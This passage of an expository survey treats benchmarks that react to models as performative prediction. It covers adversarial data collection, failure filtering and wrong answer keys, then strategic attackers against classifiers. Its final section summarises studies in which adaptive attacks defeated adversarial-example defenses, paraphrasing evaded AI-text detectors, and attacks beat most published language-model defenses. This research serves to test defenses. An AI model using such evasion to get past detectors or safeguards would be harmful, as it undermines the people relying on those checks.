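Piliouras and Yu conclude that even cautious developers produce chaos if enough of them join. This happens because each new developer in their model adds to the total influence, but a test with a fixed number of items per round would prevent that increase. Their model also lets the outcomes change, whereas annotators usually change which questions appear and not the correct answers. The theory therefore does not rule out chaos on a benchmark, but the simulation gives no reason to think it is common.

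### Annotators who learn and organizers who change the rules

The theory so far assumes that the rule of response, whether $D(\theta)$ or $T(D,\theta)$, stays the same from round to round. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed rule exists, let alone how sensitive it is. There are good reasons to doubt that a benchmark has one, because annotators get better at finding weaknesses, the platform hires new annotators, and organizers rewrite the instructions.

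*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) handles part of this by mixing the reaction with outside drift:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)D(\theta)+\alpha_tP_t.$$

The distribution $P_t$ can change in any way over time but does not depend on the model, and $\alpha_t$ is its share in round $t$. Each round has its own stable model, $\theta_t^{PS}$, so the target of retraining changes from round to round.

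The main guarantee compares the performative risk of the deployed models with that of these stable models. Over $N$ rounds,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{PR}_t(\theta_t)-\mathrm{PR}_t(\theta_t^{PS})\big]\le\frac{L}{1-q}\Big(\|\theta_1-\theta_1^{PS}\|+\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\|\theta_{t+1}^{PS}-\theta_t^{PS}\|\Big).$$

Here $q=(1-\alpha_{\min})\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ must be below 1, $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share in any round, and $L$ is the most that the performative risk can change per unit of change in the model. If $L$ = 1, $q$ = 0.6, the initial distance is 1 and the stable model moves by 0.01 per round, the bound after 100 rounds is about 5, an average of 0.05 per round. The bound is relative to the stable models, which may themselves be poor.

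A second result bounds how far the stable model can move in a round. The movement depends on changes in both $P_t$ and its share. Organizers who raise the share of freshly written items from 30% to 60% can therefore move the stable model even if neither kind of item changes.

In a simulation with credit data, retraining did better with a larger share of outside data if that data stayed fixed. If the outside data changed at random every round, retraining did better when the outside share shrank quickly.

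New instructions that take effect on a set date fit this model if they affect only items written without regard to the models being scored. Annotators who learn do not fit it, because their experience changes D(θ), the response to a given model. An annotator who has spent months working with a chatbot will write different questions for it than a beginner would. If organizers change the rules because the best models have become too good, that change is part of the benchmark's reaction to the models.

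The proof could extend beyond the mixture, because it applies the contraction argument one round at a time. It works for any sequence of maps $D_t(\theta)$ that all depend weakly enough on $\theta$. The bound is useful only if the stable models change slowly between rounds, and the theory doesn't predict how much they change when an annotator discovers a new weakness.

### Small changes in a model, large changes in the test

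Tests that select for failure can break the smoothness assumption. The derivation below starts from the definitions and does not come from the papers.

Let $D_0$ be the distribution of ordinary questions and $E_h$ the set of questions that model $h$ gets wrong. The organizers draw a share $w$ of the test from the model's errors and the rest from the ordinary questions:

$$D(h)=(1-w)D_0+w\,D_0|_{E_h}.$$

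With equal weights, the first update in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* has this form, with $w$ = 0.5.

Suppose two models, $g$ and $h$, each get 0.1% of the ordinary questions wrong and have no errors in common. They differ in correctness on just 0.2% of questions. But with $w$ = 0.5, half of the test differs between them, because half of the test for $g$ comes from $E_g$, half of the test for $h$ comes from $E_h$, and these halves share no questions.

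In general, two such models with error rate $e$ disagree on a share $2e$ of questions, while their tests differ in a share $w$ of questions. The ratio $w/(2e)$ is 250 in the example, and 2,500 if the error rate is 0.01%. It grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so no finite sensitivity bound holds for all such models.

The assumption can also fail in Perdomo and colleagues' original form, which uses parameters and earth mover's distance. Suppose the questions are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" between 0.25 and 0.75. A model consists of two cutoffs and answers "yes" between them. Model $g$ has cutoffs at 0.251 and 0.75, so it errs only just above 0.25. Model $h$ has them at 0.25 and 0.751, so it errs only just above 0.75. The parameters are only 0.0014 apart, but half of the probability must move 0.5, so the tests are 0.25 apart. The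 ratio of the distance between tests to the distance between parameters is therefore about 177, and it grows tenfold if the errors become ten times rarer.

The ratio depends on the distance between the errors. If the models instead had lower cutoffs of 0.249 and 0.251, their errors would be next to each other and the ratio would be only 0.25. Smoothness fails when rare errors are far apart, as they may be if one language model makes mistakes with negation and another with long division.

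Measuring the model by its predictions doesn't help, because the sensitivity under the χ² condition that Mofakhami and colleagues use for neural networks also grows without limit as errors become rarer. It is about 250,000 in the example with 0.1% errors.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that for retraining to converge, it must reduce the loss on given data by more than the resulting shift adds. Here the two amounts are equal. On the test built in response to $h$, $h$ has an error rate of 50.05% and $g$ has one of 0.05%. When the developer switches to $g$, the annotators replace the failure items, and the error rate returns to 50.05%.

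Selecting for failure does not always have this effect. Suppose annotators have limited time and find fewer failures in better models, so $w$ is ten times the error rate. For the two models with 0.1% errors, $w$ is then 1%, and the ratio stays at 5 however rare the errors become. The jump comes from filling a fixed share of the test with failures, however hard they are to find. Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures would still exist despite such jumps.

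### What the developer minimizes and what the evaluator needs

In the theory, the developer wants a low loss on the test that results from the benchmark's reaction to its model. An evaluator wants to know how good the model is, so a low loss is useful to them only if it reflects the model's quality.

On the failure-selected test, an imperfect model with error rate $e$ on ordinary questions has a performative risk of

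$$(1-w)e+w.$$

With $w$ = 0.5, an error rate of 0.1% becomes a score of 50.05%, and an error rate of 10% becomes 55%. The second model makes a hundred times as many mistakes as the first, but their scores differ by only about five points. Every model fails all the items selected for its own failures, so those items don't show how often it fails. They can still be informative about other models, which may not share the weakness.

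Steering increases the conflict between the developer's aims and the evaluator's. The optimal coin model lowers its loss by exaggerating its forecasts. This is legitimate for the developer, but for an evaluator comparing forecasting skill, the lower loss is a measurement error. Convergence doesn't remove the error, because scores can settle at values that favor the wrong model.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* instead judges success by a model's error rate on a fixed distribution that represents all the questions of interest, which is much closer to what an evaluator needs. But the paper studies whether a benchmark leads developers to build better models, and a benchmark can do that even if its published scores are nearly useless. For example, a thousand questions that a model gets wrong may be excellent training data but a poor basis for estimating its overall error rate.

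An evaluator wants a way of collecting items that keeps the published score close to some quantity $Q(\theta)$, such as the error rate on a fixed distribution, for every model of interest. Performative prediction instead takes the collection rule as given and looks for the best model. Narang and colleagues note that their distribution map also leaves implicit a second game, between the decision-makers and the people who respond. On a benchmark, that map includes the organizers' choices, so the theory treats those choices as fixed even though an evaluator can change them.

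| Part of the theory | Does it carry over? | On a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Performative and decoupled risk | Yes | Error rates on a model's own round and on rounds that other models provoked |
| Stability versus optimality | Yes | Fitting the items one provokes differs from provoking easier items |
| No memory | With changes | The next test depends on the current one; gradual replacement slows convergence |
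| A single learner | With changes | Stable and Nash equilibria among developers; total influence matters more than their number |
| A fixed rule of response | With changes | The guarantee covers outside drift, but not annotators who learn |
| A smooth reaction | Not if failures fill a fixed share of the test | Nearly identical models can provoke very different tests |
| A convex loss | No | Leaderboards count mistakes, and neural networks are not convex in their parameters |
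| Minimizing performative risk | No, for the evaluator | A low score can come from an easier test |

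## What happens when items are chosen because models fail them?

If organizers fill half of a test with items that a model has already failed, the model will get at least 50% of the test wrong. That is why the models that get 0.1% and 10% of ordinary questions wrong ended up only about five points apart. On a test of 1,000 items, both models fail the 500 selected items, plus an average of 0.5 and 50 of the ordinary ones. The selected half therefore adds nothing to the comparison, and 1,000 ordinary questions would have measured the difference more precisely. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made up entirely of its own errors. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) mentions in a footnote that someone could build such a benchmark against any model that still makes mistakes.

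Other models' scores on the same test do vary. Let $e_\theta$ be the error rate of model θ on ordinary questions, $w$ the share of selected items, and $s(\varphi,\theta)$ the share of φ's failures that θ fails too. Then

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)=(1-w)\,e_\theta+w\,s(\varphi,\theta).$$

For the target model, $s$ is 1. For a rival whose mistakes are unrelated to the target's, $s$ equals $e_\theta$, so the rival has the same error rate on this test as on ordinary questions. With $w$ = 0.5, such a rival that gets 40% of ordinary questions wrong scores better on this test than a target that gets 0.1% of them wrong. A rival with the same 40% error rate that tends to miss the questions the target misses would do worse, because its $s$ would be higher.

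An evaluator can still learn something about a model from how hard its failures were to find. If annotators need 10,000 attempts to fool one model 500 times and 1,000 attempts to fool another 500 times, the first model is probably better, although each fails all 500 of the items collected against it. *Dynabench* reports this difficulty as the validated model error rate, which is the number of errors that other people confirmed divided by the number of examples that annotators wrote. The rate ranged from 33% for natural language inference to 44% for hate speech in the platform's first four tasks. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, it fell below 10% for crowd workers.

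Selecting items that fool the model does not predetermine this rate, because attempts that failed to fool it still count in the denominator. But the rate also depends on the annotators' skill and the interface they use, which is one reason *Dynabench* warns against comparing it across tasks.

### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of target model matters. They replaced the annotators with AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from an existing test. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on a partly trained target model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They ran it on four datasets with each of 18 language models as the target, then scored fully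 trained versions of all 18 on every filtered test.

Filtering with stronger targets left harder tests. On MNLI, a test of natural language inference with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest target, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

When the filter and the scored model came from the same pretrained model, the scored model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The effect is milder than in the 50% example because AFLite removes items that weak classifiers can answer, instead of selecting items that the finished model gets wrong.

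The ranking of the other models also changed depending on which model was the target. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may be so close that chance decides their order. With the strongest filters, all scores on MNLI and a similar dataset fell between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over that range would be 0.6 points apart, while the sampling error of one score is about 1.5 points on a filtered test of 1,000 items. More items would reduce this error but would not remove the target model's disadvantage.

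Annotators seem to have a similar effect. The target in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI was RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at chance on these rounds and that RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. They draw no firm conclusion, because only two of their 18 models had served as targets for annotators. Human annotation is expensive, but an algorithm can produce a test targeting each model and score every model on every test.

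### A simulated benchmark that follows class accuracy

Demirel and colleagues treat dynamic benchmarking explicitly as performative prediction. Their simulation, published in October 2024, covers five datasets, three of images (CIFAR100, ImageNet100 and TerraIncognita) and two of text (Amazon reviews and AGNews). In each of 200 rounds, the model's accuracy on each class determines how common that class will be in the next round. With $S_i$ for the accuracy on class $i$, the printed rule is

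$$P_{t+1}(Y=i)=\frac{\exp(S_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/\tau)}.$$

The parameter τ sets the strength of the reaction. According to both the text and the formula, a negative τ gives the adversarial case, in which classes with high accuracy become rarer. But the appendix lists only positive values, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for CIFAR100, which would make the test easier if taken literally. The reported drops in accuracy fit the adversarial case, so the appendix probably omits the minus signs.

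For example, suppose a model gets 90% of one class right and 60% of another, for an average of 75%. With τ = −0.1, the harder class makes up 95% of the next round, and accuracy falls to 61%. With τ = +0.1, the easier class makes up 95%, and accuracy rises to 89%.

Expanding the formula for a weak reaction shows that accuracy falls by approximately the variance of the class accuracies divided by the absolute value of τ. With τ = −0.5, the model in the example falls from 75% to 71%. Another model that gets 74% of each class right stays at 74% and now ranks higher. This benchmark therefore rewards even performance across classes as well as high average accuracy.

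#### Anticipating the next round

Demirel and colleagues add a small network, called the adapter, and leave the pretrained model unchanged. The adapter predicts the next round's class shares from the current class accuracies. It then multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's predicted share to its share in the original training data, and the class with the highest product becomes the answer. If the model gives class A 60% and class B 40%, but the adapter predicts that B will rise from 50% of the items to 95%, the answer changes from A to B.

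The experiments used three strengths of reaction, which lowered accuracy by 2, 5 and 10 points in the first shift away from a balanced test. Under the strongest reaction, the adapter improved average accuracy over the unadjusted model by 3.31 points on CIFAR100 and 4.25 on ImageNet100. An oracle given the true class shares gained 9.4 and 6.88 points. On the text datasets, the adapter gained 2.83 points on Amazon reviews and 1.3 on AGNews.

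Under the strongest reaction, fine-tuning the whole model on each round's data did worse than leaving it unchanged. Fine-tuning shifted the model's predictions toward the classes that had just been common, but other classes were more common in the next round. Under a weak reaction, fine-tuning roughly matched the adapter on the two large image datasets. On TerraIncognita, which has only ten classes, fine-tuning beat even the oracle under the weak and moderate reactions.

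The adapter's gains come from better guesses about which classes the test will contain, since the underlying model recognizes images exactly as well as before. The gain is real for a deployed system that faces this mix of images, but an evaluator who wants to compare image recognition would have to subtract it.

#### A changed ranking

Demirel and colleagues also trained several models on CIFAR100 from different random starting points. They scored each one on a balanced test and then on the test that resulted from deploying it. The accuracies of the top three were:

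| Model | Balanced test | Own resulting test | Adapter's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.60% | 72.50% | 76.42% |
| 2 | 82.12% | 78.72% | 77.66% |
| 3 | 81.80% | 75.90% | 77.53% |

The model that scores highest on the balanced test scores lowest on the resulting tests, while the other two keep their order. In the second column, each model is scored on a different test, so the figures do not show which would score highest on a shared one.

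Among the eight models in the appendix, the reaction never reversed the order of two models that were more than two points apart on the balanced test. The adapter's forecasts ranked the eight correctly except for placing one model one position too low.

All of this depends on a reaction that the researchers programmed, and real annotators do not follow such a formula.

### Do further rounds produce better models?

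*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* calculates how much such a benchmark can improve models if developers can always reach an error rate of at most $e$ on the current data. (The paper calls this rate ε, which stands for sensitivity elsewhere in the theory.) After the first round, the data are half ordinary questions and half questions the first model got wrong. The second model can therefore be wrong on at most a fraction $2e$ of the first model's errors, so both models are wrong on at most $2e^2$ of ordinary questions. With a third model added, a majority vote of the three is wrong on at most $11e^2$, or 0.11% if $e$ is 1%. Further rounds may then bring little improvement, since for any number of them there are cases in which the vote's error stays above $e^2/8$. In simulations on an image dataset and a language dataset, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible.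 A more complicated scheme, which runs several three-round benchmarks in sequence and combines their models, lowers the error to the order of $e^3$. These guarantees apply to the vote, not to the individual models that a leaderboard would rank.

### How selection collects wrong answer keys

A model also "fails" when it answers correctly and the answer key is wrong. Suppose that a share δ of the keys in a pool of questions is wrong, that the model's true error rate is $e$, and that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of wrong keys among its recorded failures is then

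$$\frac{\delta}{\delta+(1-\delta)e}.$$

With 2% wrong keys, they account for 17% of the failures of a model with a true error rate of 10%, and 67% if the rate is 1%. The better the model, the more of its failures are really mistakes in the key. Reviewers can counter this, but they have to improve as fast as the models do:

| True error rate | Failures due to the key, 2% wrong keys | Failures due to the key, 0.2% wrong keys |
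|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 67% |

A model that makes no mistakes would fail only the items with wrong answer keys. If such items make up half the test, and the other half comes from the same pool, where 2% of the keys are wrong, the model would score 49%.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* proves a related result for the case where a share δ of the questions has randomly assigned labels. If δ is larger than the error rate that developers can reach, these questions soon make up a substantial fraction of the benchmark, and they continue to do so for a number of rounds that grows with the ratio of δ to that error rate. Models trained on the benchmark may then do unexpectedly badly on the correctly labeled questions.

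The filtering experiment supports the same conclusion. Five people had labeled each item in MNLI and in SNLI, another inference dataset. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the target model, the less the labelers had agreed on the items that remained. Labelers may disagree because an item is difficult or ambiguous, so disagreement does not prove that the answer key is wrong. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. Simple accuracy still marks a model wrong on these examples when it gives the minority reading.

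An OpenAI audit from February 2026 examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The overall rate could be higher than 16.4%, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. However, the 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500, because the auditors looked where flawed tests were most likely to be.

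Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult questions written by experts. Its organizers used a similar filter, removing submitted questions that leading models answered well. Audits should therefore find a higher share of wrong answer keys in the exam than among all the submitted questions. To find out how much the filter contributed, auditors would also have to check a sample of the questions it removed.

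### Which of these benchmarks react?

Selecting failures once is different from continuing to select them as models change. The examples so far fall at various points in between:

| Test | Who or what selects failures | Do new models change the items? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round tasks on Dynabench | Annotators | Yes, when the owner starts a round against new models |
| *Adversarial NLI* | Annotators, over three rounds | They did during collection; the finished rounds stay fixed |
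| Humanity's Last Exam | Organizers, using models as a filter | Only the models in the filter affected the selection |
| SWE-bench Verified | Auditors, after release | No |
| The simulation by Demirel and colleagues | A formula | Yes, as programmed |

Dynabench is the clearest real case. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala et al., 2022) describes how a task's owner can start a new round with different target models and source texts, and can change the annotators' instructions at any time. By then, the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of data collection, with about 559,000 examples. That averages 1.6 rounds per task, so few tasks can have gone through a long series of reactions. Some tasks collected no data. For example, a machine-translation competition used the platform only for its leaderboard and to run the models.

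Filtering a test once lowers the scores of the models used in the filter, but it does not keep later models' scores low. If a later model learns to answer the questions that earlier models failed, its score can rise until only errors in the answer key limit it. Because the filter lowered the early scores, they are a poor baseline for measuring how fast models improve.

### The dispute over adversarial collection

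One reason to choose items that models fail is that ordinary tests can miss important weaknesses. *Dynabench* points out that models reached the top of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year of its release, yet high-scoring models still failed simple examples. Ordinary tests also measure average performance, but someone who relies on a model in a critical system needs to know about its worst cases. Every failure that annotators find can also be used to train a better model.

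The best evidence for adversarial data collection comes from hate speech detection. Over four rounds, annotators fooled the target models less and less often, and the models from the later rounds had the highest accuracy on every round's data. The last model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The separate set matters because the annotators' success rate could also have fallen because they were tired. The result supports training on adversarial data, but it does not show that a score on the newest round measures general ability.

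Adversarial data have had mixed results even as training material. *Dynabench* reports that replacing ordinary training data with the same amount of Adversarial NLI data improved performance, especially when the training set was small. In question answering, training only on adversarial examples made models worse on ordinary ones, but training on a mixture of the two avoided this. Phang and colleagues cite later studies in which training on adversarial data improved performance on other adversarial tests but worsened it on data from new sources, although collecting the data over many rounds gave better results.

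Bowman and Dahl object that selecting items the target model fails rewards other models for being different from it, even if they are no better. A developer can lower $s(\varphi,\theta)$, the share of the target's failures that its own model repeats, without lowering its model's error rate on ordinary questions. They suggest that a developer could do this by training on none of the target's training data. The new model's own characteristic mistakes will not count against it, because no items were chosen to expose them.

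Their second objection is that selection removes items testing skills the target has mastered. If the target is good at negation, the test may contain hardly any negation, and a later model could lose the skill without a drop in its score.

*Dynabench* anticipates several of these objections. To keep models from forgetting old skills, it recommends scoring them on all previous rounds and on good static tests, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. This works for any skill the older tests cover. It also recommends mixing in ordinary examples to measure both average and worst-case performance. But if organizers publish only one combined score, the share of selected items will again largely determine the target's result.

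Another remedy is to use several models with different architectures as targets, so that the items do not depend too heavily on any one. The second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI used a group of targets, but all were versions of RoBERTa-Large. The fourth round, on Dynabench, combined two architectures. A group makes it harder for a new model to outscore the targets merely by being different, since it has to differ from all of them. The targets would still fail most of the selected items. Phang and colleagues expect that combining targets would reduce the disadvantage of any single one but require much more computing, and that the filter would still favor items on which people disagree.

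Bowman and Dahl would rather repair static tests, with broader coverage, more reliable labels and many more items. OpenAI's audit suggests that static tests need reliable labels as much as adversarial ones do. Large tests are expensive, however, and Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars even under optimistic assumptions. Adversarial examples cost more per item. *Dynabench* puts the price at about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, against $0.50 and $0.64 for the validated examples in two ordinary inference datasets, but argues that a test which stays difficult for longer may be worth the extra cost.

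The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bowman and Dahl see a place for occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests, with organizers comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. This measure is close to Dynabench's validated error rate if the same annotators work on every system under the same conditions. Such a competition would need many attempts once failures become rare. If annotators succeed 5% of the time against one model and 4% against another, they need about 3,400 attempts per model for the difference to reach twice its sampling error.

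## What changes when the test is an attacker?

Annotators look for a model's mistakes because an organizer asks them to, whereas a spammer rewords a message to get it delivered, and only while delivery is worth the effort. If we know what attackers want and how much effort each change takes, we can derive the distribution map instead of assuming one.

Computer scientists call this setting strategic classification. An institution deploys a classifier, and the people it classifies alter their own data to get a better result. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, this is arguably the mechanism that research on performative prediction considers most often. In the standard example, a bank scores loan applicants for their risk of default, and the applicants adjust whatever the score depends on.

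### How far does an attacker move?

To build the distribution map, Perdomo and colleagues draw a person with features $x$ and true label $y$ from the original population, let that person pick the new features $x'$ that maximize utility minus cost, and record the new features with the old label. They keep the old label because they assume the change is cosmetic, so an applicant who closes a credit line gets a better score but is no more likely to repay.

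Suppose the classifier's score is $\theta^\top x$, where a high score means "likely to default" or "likely to be spam". The attacker's utility is minus the score, and the cost grows with the square of the distance moved. The attacker therefore maximizes

$$-\theta^\top x'-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\|x'-x\|_2^2.$$

At the maximum the slope in $x'$ is zero, so $-\theta-(x'-x)/\varepsilon=0$, and hence

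$$x'=x-\varepsilon\theta.$$

The attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, in whichever direction lowers the score. A move of length $d$ carries a penalty of $d^2/(2\varepsilon)$, so if ε is ten times as large, the penalty for the same move is a tenth as large and the attacker moves ten times as far. The score drops by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|^2$, and the penalty offsets half of that gain.

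This ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. Under two classifiers θ and θ′, each person ends up at $x-\varepsilon\theta$ and $x-\varepsilon\theta'$ respectively, which are $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ apart. Retraining is therefore sure to converge if evasion is difficult enough that ε < γ/β.

Some features are easier to change than others. If feature $j$ has its own constant $\varepsilon_j$, the same calculation gives $x'_j=x_j-\varepsilon_j\theta_j$, and the sensitivity is the largest of the $\varepsilon_j$. A date of birth can't be changed, so it has $\varepsilon_j=0$. Kehrenberg and colleagues also mention features that can change in only one direction, such as the number of previous loans. The formula doesn't cover these features.

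### The defender moves first

A spam filter goes live before the spammers respond to it. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the move that turns out best once the follower has made its best response. For the defender, this means

$$\theta_{SE}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell\big((x-\varepsilon\theta,\,y);\theta\big)\big].$$

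The pairs $(x-\varepsilon\theta, y)$ follow the distribution $D(\theta)$ given by the distribution map. The defender therefore minimizes the performative risk, and the Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum.

A defender who retrains after each wave of attacks behaves differently, because each retraining treats the latest attacks as if they would stay put. An invented example shows the difference. Half of all messages are attacks, and the detector sees a single feature $x$, say how pushy the wording is. Attacks start at $x=1$. Honest messages average 0, with an average square of 0.5, and their senders do not react. The detector outputs θx, should output 1 for attacks and 0 for honest messages, and incurs squared loss. With ε = 0.5, attackers move to $1-0.5\theta$, so

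$$\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)=\tfrac12\big(1-\theta(1-\tfrac12\varphi)\big)^2+\tfrac14\theta^2.$$

The weight on wording that best fits the original attacks is θ = 0.667. Attackers then tone their wording down from 1 to 0.667, and retraining compensates for the weaker signal by raising the weight to 0.706, before it settles at 0.704. The Stackelberg defender instead chooses a lower weight, 0.547, which gives attackers less reason to change their wording, so the wording still helps identify them.

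| Detector | θ | Loss on original attacks | Loss on attacks against the first detector | Loss on attacks against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.667 | 0.1667 | 0.2654 | 0.2654 |
| Retrained until stable | 0.704 | 0.1677 | 0.2647 | 0.2718 |
| Stackelberg | 0.547 | 0.1775 | 0.2767 | 0.2564 |

Retraining left the defender with a higher loss (0.2718) than doing nothing (0.2654), even though each round reduced the loss on the attacks in use at the time.

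Perdomo and colleagues limit how much a defender can lose in this way. The stable and the optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where $L$ again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the parameters change by one unit, the performative risk can change by at most $L_\theta$ directly and by $L\varepsilon$ through the attackers' response. Multiplying the two gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{PS})-\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{SE})\le\frac{2L\varepsilon\,(L_\theta+L\varepsilon)}{\gamma}.$$

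For small ε the gap shrinks at least in proportion to ε. A defender whose attackers find evasion difficult can therefore just keep retraining and lose little.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They used 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They treated these people as the whole population, so there was no sampling noise. Each person had ten features, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The bank used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which gave a minimum curvature γ of 1000/18,357, or about 0.054.

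The main runs used ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1000. Since β was at least 2, the convergence theorem covers only ε below about 0.027, which leaves just 0.01. None of the four values met the corresponding condition for gradient steps. Full retraining still settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Gradient steps followed the same pattern but took far longer. The theorem's limit on ε was therefore stricter than necessary for this bank.

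The largest values of ε seem unrealistic. With ε = 100, a weight of 0.1 on a feature makes every applicant change that feature by ten standard deviations.

In another run, with ε = 80, the researchers recorded the bank's loss before and after the applicants responded in each round. The loss stayed at roughly 0.61 to 0.62 and the accuracy at around 70%. A bank that gave every applicant a 45% chance of default would have a loss of 0.688, and one that predicted that everyone would repay would be right about 55% of the time. The researchers also ran a version with only two features, both of which applicants could manipulate, to plot the whole performative risk. Retraining ended close to the optimum when the reaction was weak and oscillated when it was strong.

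The divergence depends on whether the bank's model has an intercept (a constant term) that carries no penalty. Every applicant, including those who would repay, moves by the same amount, −εθ, so all scores fall equally and the applicants' order doesn't change. The bank could undo the reaction by adding a constant to every score. With an unpenalized intercept, the first retraining recovers the original weights, the second corrects the intercept, and nothing changes after that, however large ε is. The resulting model is also the optimum.

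Perdomo and colleagues' objective penalizes every parameter, so it also penalizes this correction. WhyNot, a simulation package that includes a version of their bank, leaves the intercept out of the penalty. With exact fitting, retraining in that version should settle after two rounds for any ε. The bank simulation therefore does not show that easy evasion makes retraining fail in general. In the pushy-wording example, by contrast, adding a constant would not undo the reaction, because only the attackers move, becoming more like the honest senders.

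### Why recorded attacks give the wrong number

A team with a new detector usually has an archive of attacks on the old one. Scores on the archive estimate DPR(old, new), but the team needs PR(new). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the difference steering. In the example, with steering as the second term, PR(new) is 0.2647 + 0.0071 = 0.2718 for the retrained detector and 0.2767 − 0.0203 = 0.2564 for the Stackelberg detector. A team that chose by scores on attacks against the first detector would pick the retrained detector, the worst of the three, and reject the Stackelberg detector, the best.

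The error can be much larger if attackers only care about getting through. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe loan applicants whose utility is 1 if the bank accepts them and 0 otherwise. With the same quadratic cost, crossing the cutoff from distance $d$ has a cost of $d^2/(2\varepsilon)$, so it is worthwhile only if $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, everyone within a distance of 1 moves just past the cutoff and everyone else stays where they are.

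If the applicants are spammers, the archive contains a cluster of messages just on the safe side of the old cutoff. Shifting the cutoff slightly catches the entire cluster and blocks hardly any honest mail, so the new detector scores very well on the archive. Once it is live, the spammers change their messages a little more, and nearly all of them get through again.

An adaptive test avoids this by letting attackers study the new defense before they attack it. Researchers came to insist on such tests after a series of failed defenses against adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier misread them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defenses from a single conference. They designed attacks for these defenses and defeated six completely and one partly.

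Two years later, many researchers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They had chosen the thirteen as instructive cases, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defenses fail. It does show that designers can run adaptive attacks on their own defense and miss one that works.

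Detectors of AI-written text have the same weakness. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) rewrote machine-generated passages with a paraphrasing model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one detector caught 70.3% of the originals but only 4.6% of the paraphrases. They also proposed a defense in which the provider of a language model searches its past outputs for similar passages. This defense caught between 80% and 97% of the paraphrases, but nobody had tuned the paraphrasing model against it, so this figure too measures performance against attacks that had not yet adapted.

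Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defenses for language models.

### A measured attack is only a lower bound

Even an adaptive test measures only the attacks that its testers found. Suppose the testers in the pushy-wording example run out of time halfway to their best response. They would measure a loss of 0.210 for the first detector, although attackers with more time would raise it to 0.265. Apart from sampling error, the measured loss is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

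Lower bounds on how often a defense fails are hard to compare. If testers break one defense on 30% of items and another on 10%, the second may be stronger, or its weaknesses may just be harder to find. Giving both teams the same time and tools helps, but a defense that slows down a week-long search might still fail in a month.

Attackers also know less than the theory assumes. The formula $x'=x-\varepsilon\theta$ requires them to know θ exactly, but they usually see only a model's outputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite work in which people must estimate the classifier from a limited number of examples. A private model should therefore provoke weaker attacks at first. As attackers collect more examples, their estimates improve and their attacks get stronger. The attacks can therefore change while the defense stays the same, although $D(\theta)$ is supposed to depend only on the defense.

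Whether changes carry over from one round to the next can matter even more. The simulated applicants of Perdomo and colleagues return to their original features before each response. WhyNot has an optional setting in which they start from where the last round left them, so the code subtracts εθ again every round, even if the bank never changes its classifier. With this rule, attacks on the first detector in the wording example would move from 1 to 0.667, then 0.333, then 0. The detector's loss would rise from 0.265 in the first round of attacks to 0.414 in the second and 0.611 in the third. By the third round, a detector that output 0 for every message would do better, with a loss of 0.5.

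Real attackers would eventually stop changing their messages, because a sales pitch toned down far enough no longer sells anything. The code leaves out this limit because it penalizes attackers only for their latest change, not for the total distance from the message they wanted to send. Still, a test that stopped after one wave of attacks would have measured 0.265 and missed the effect of later waves.

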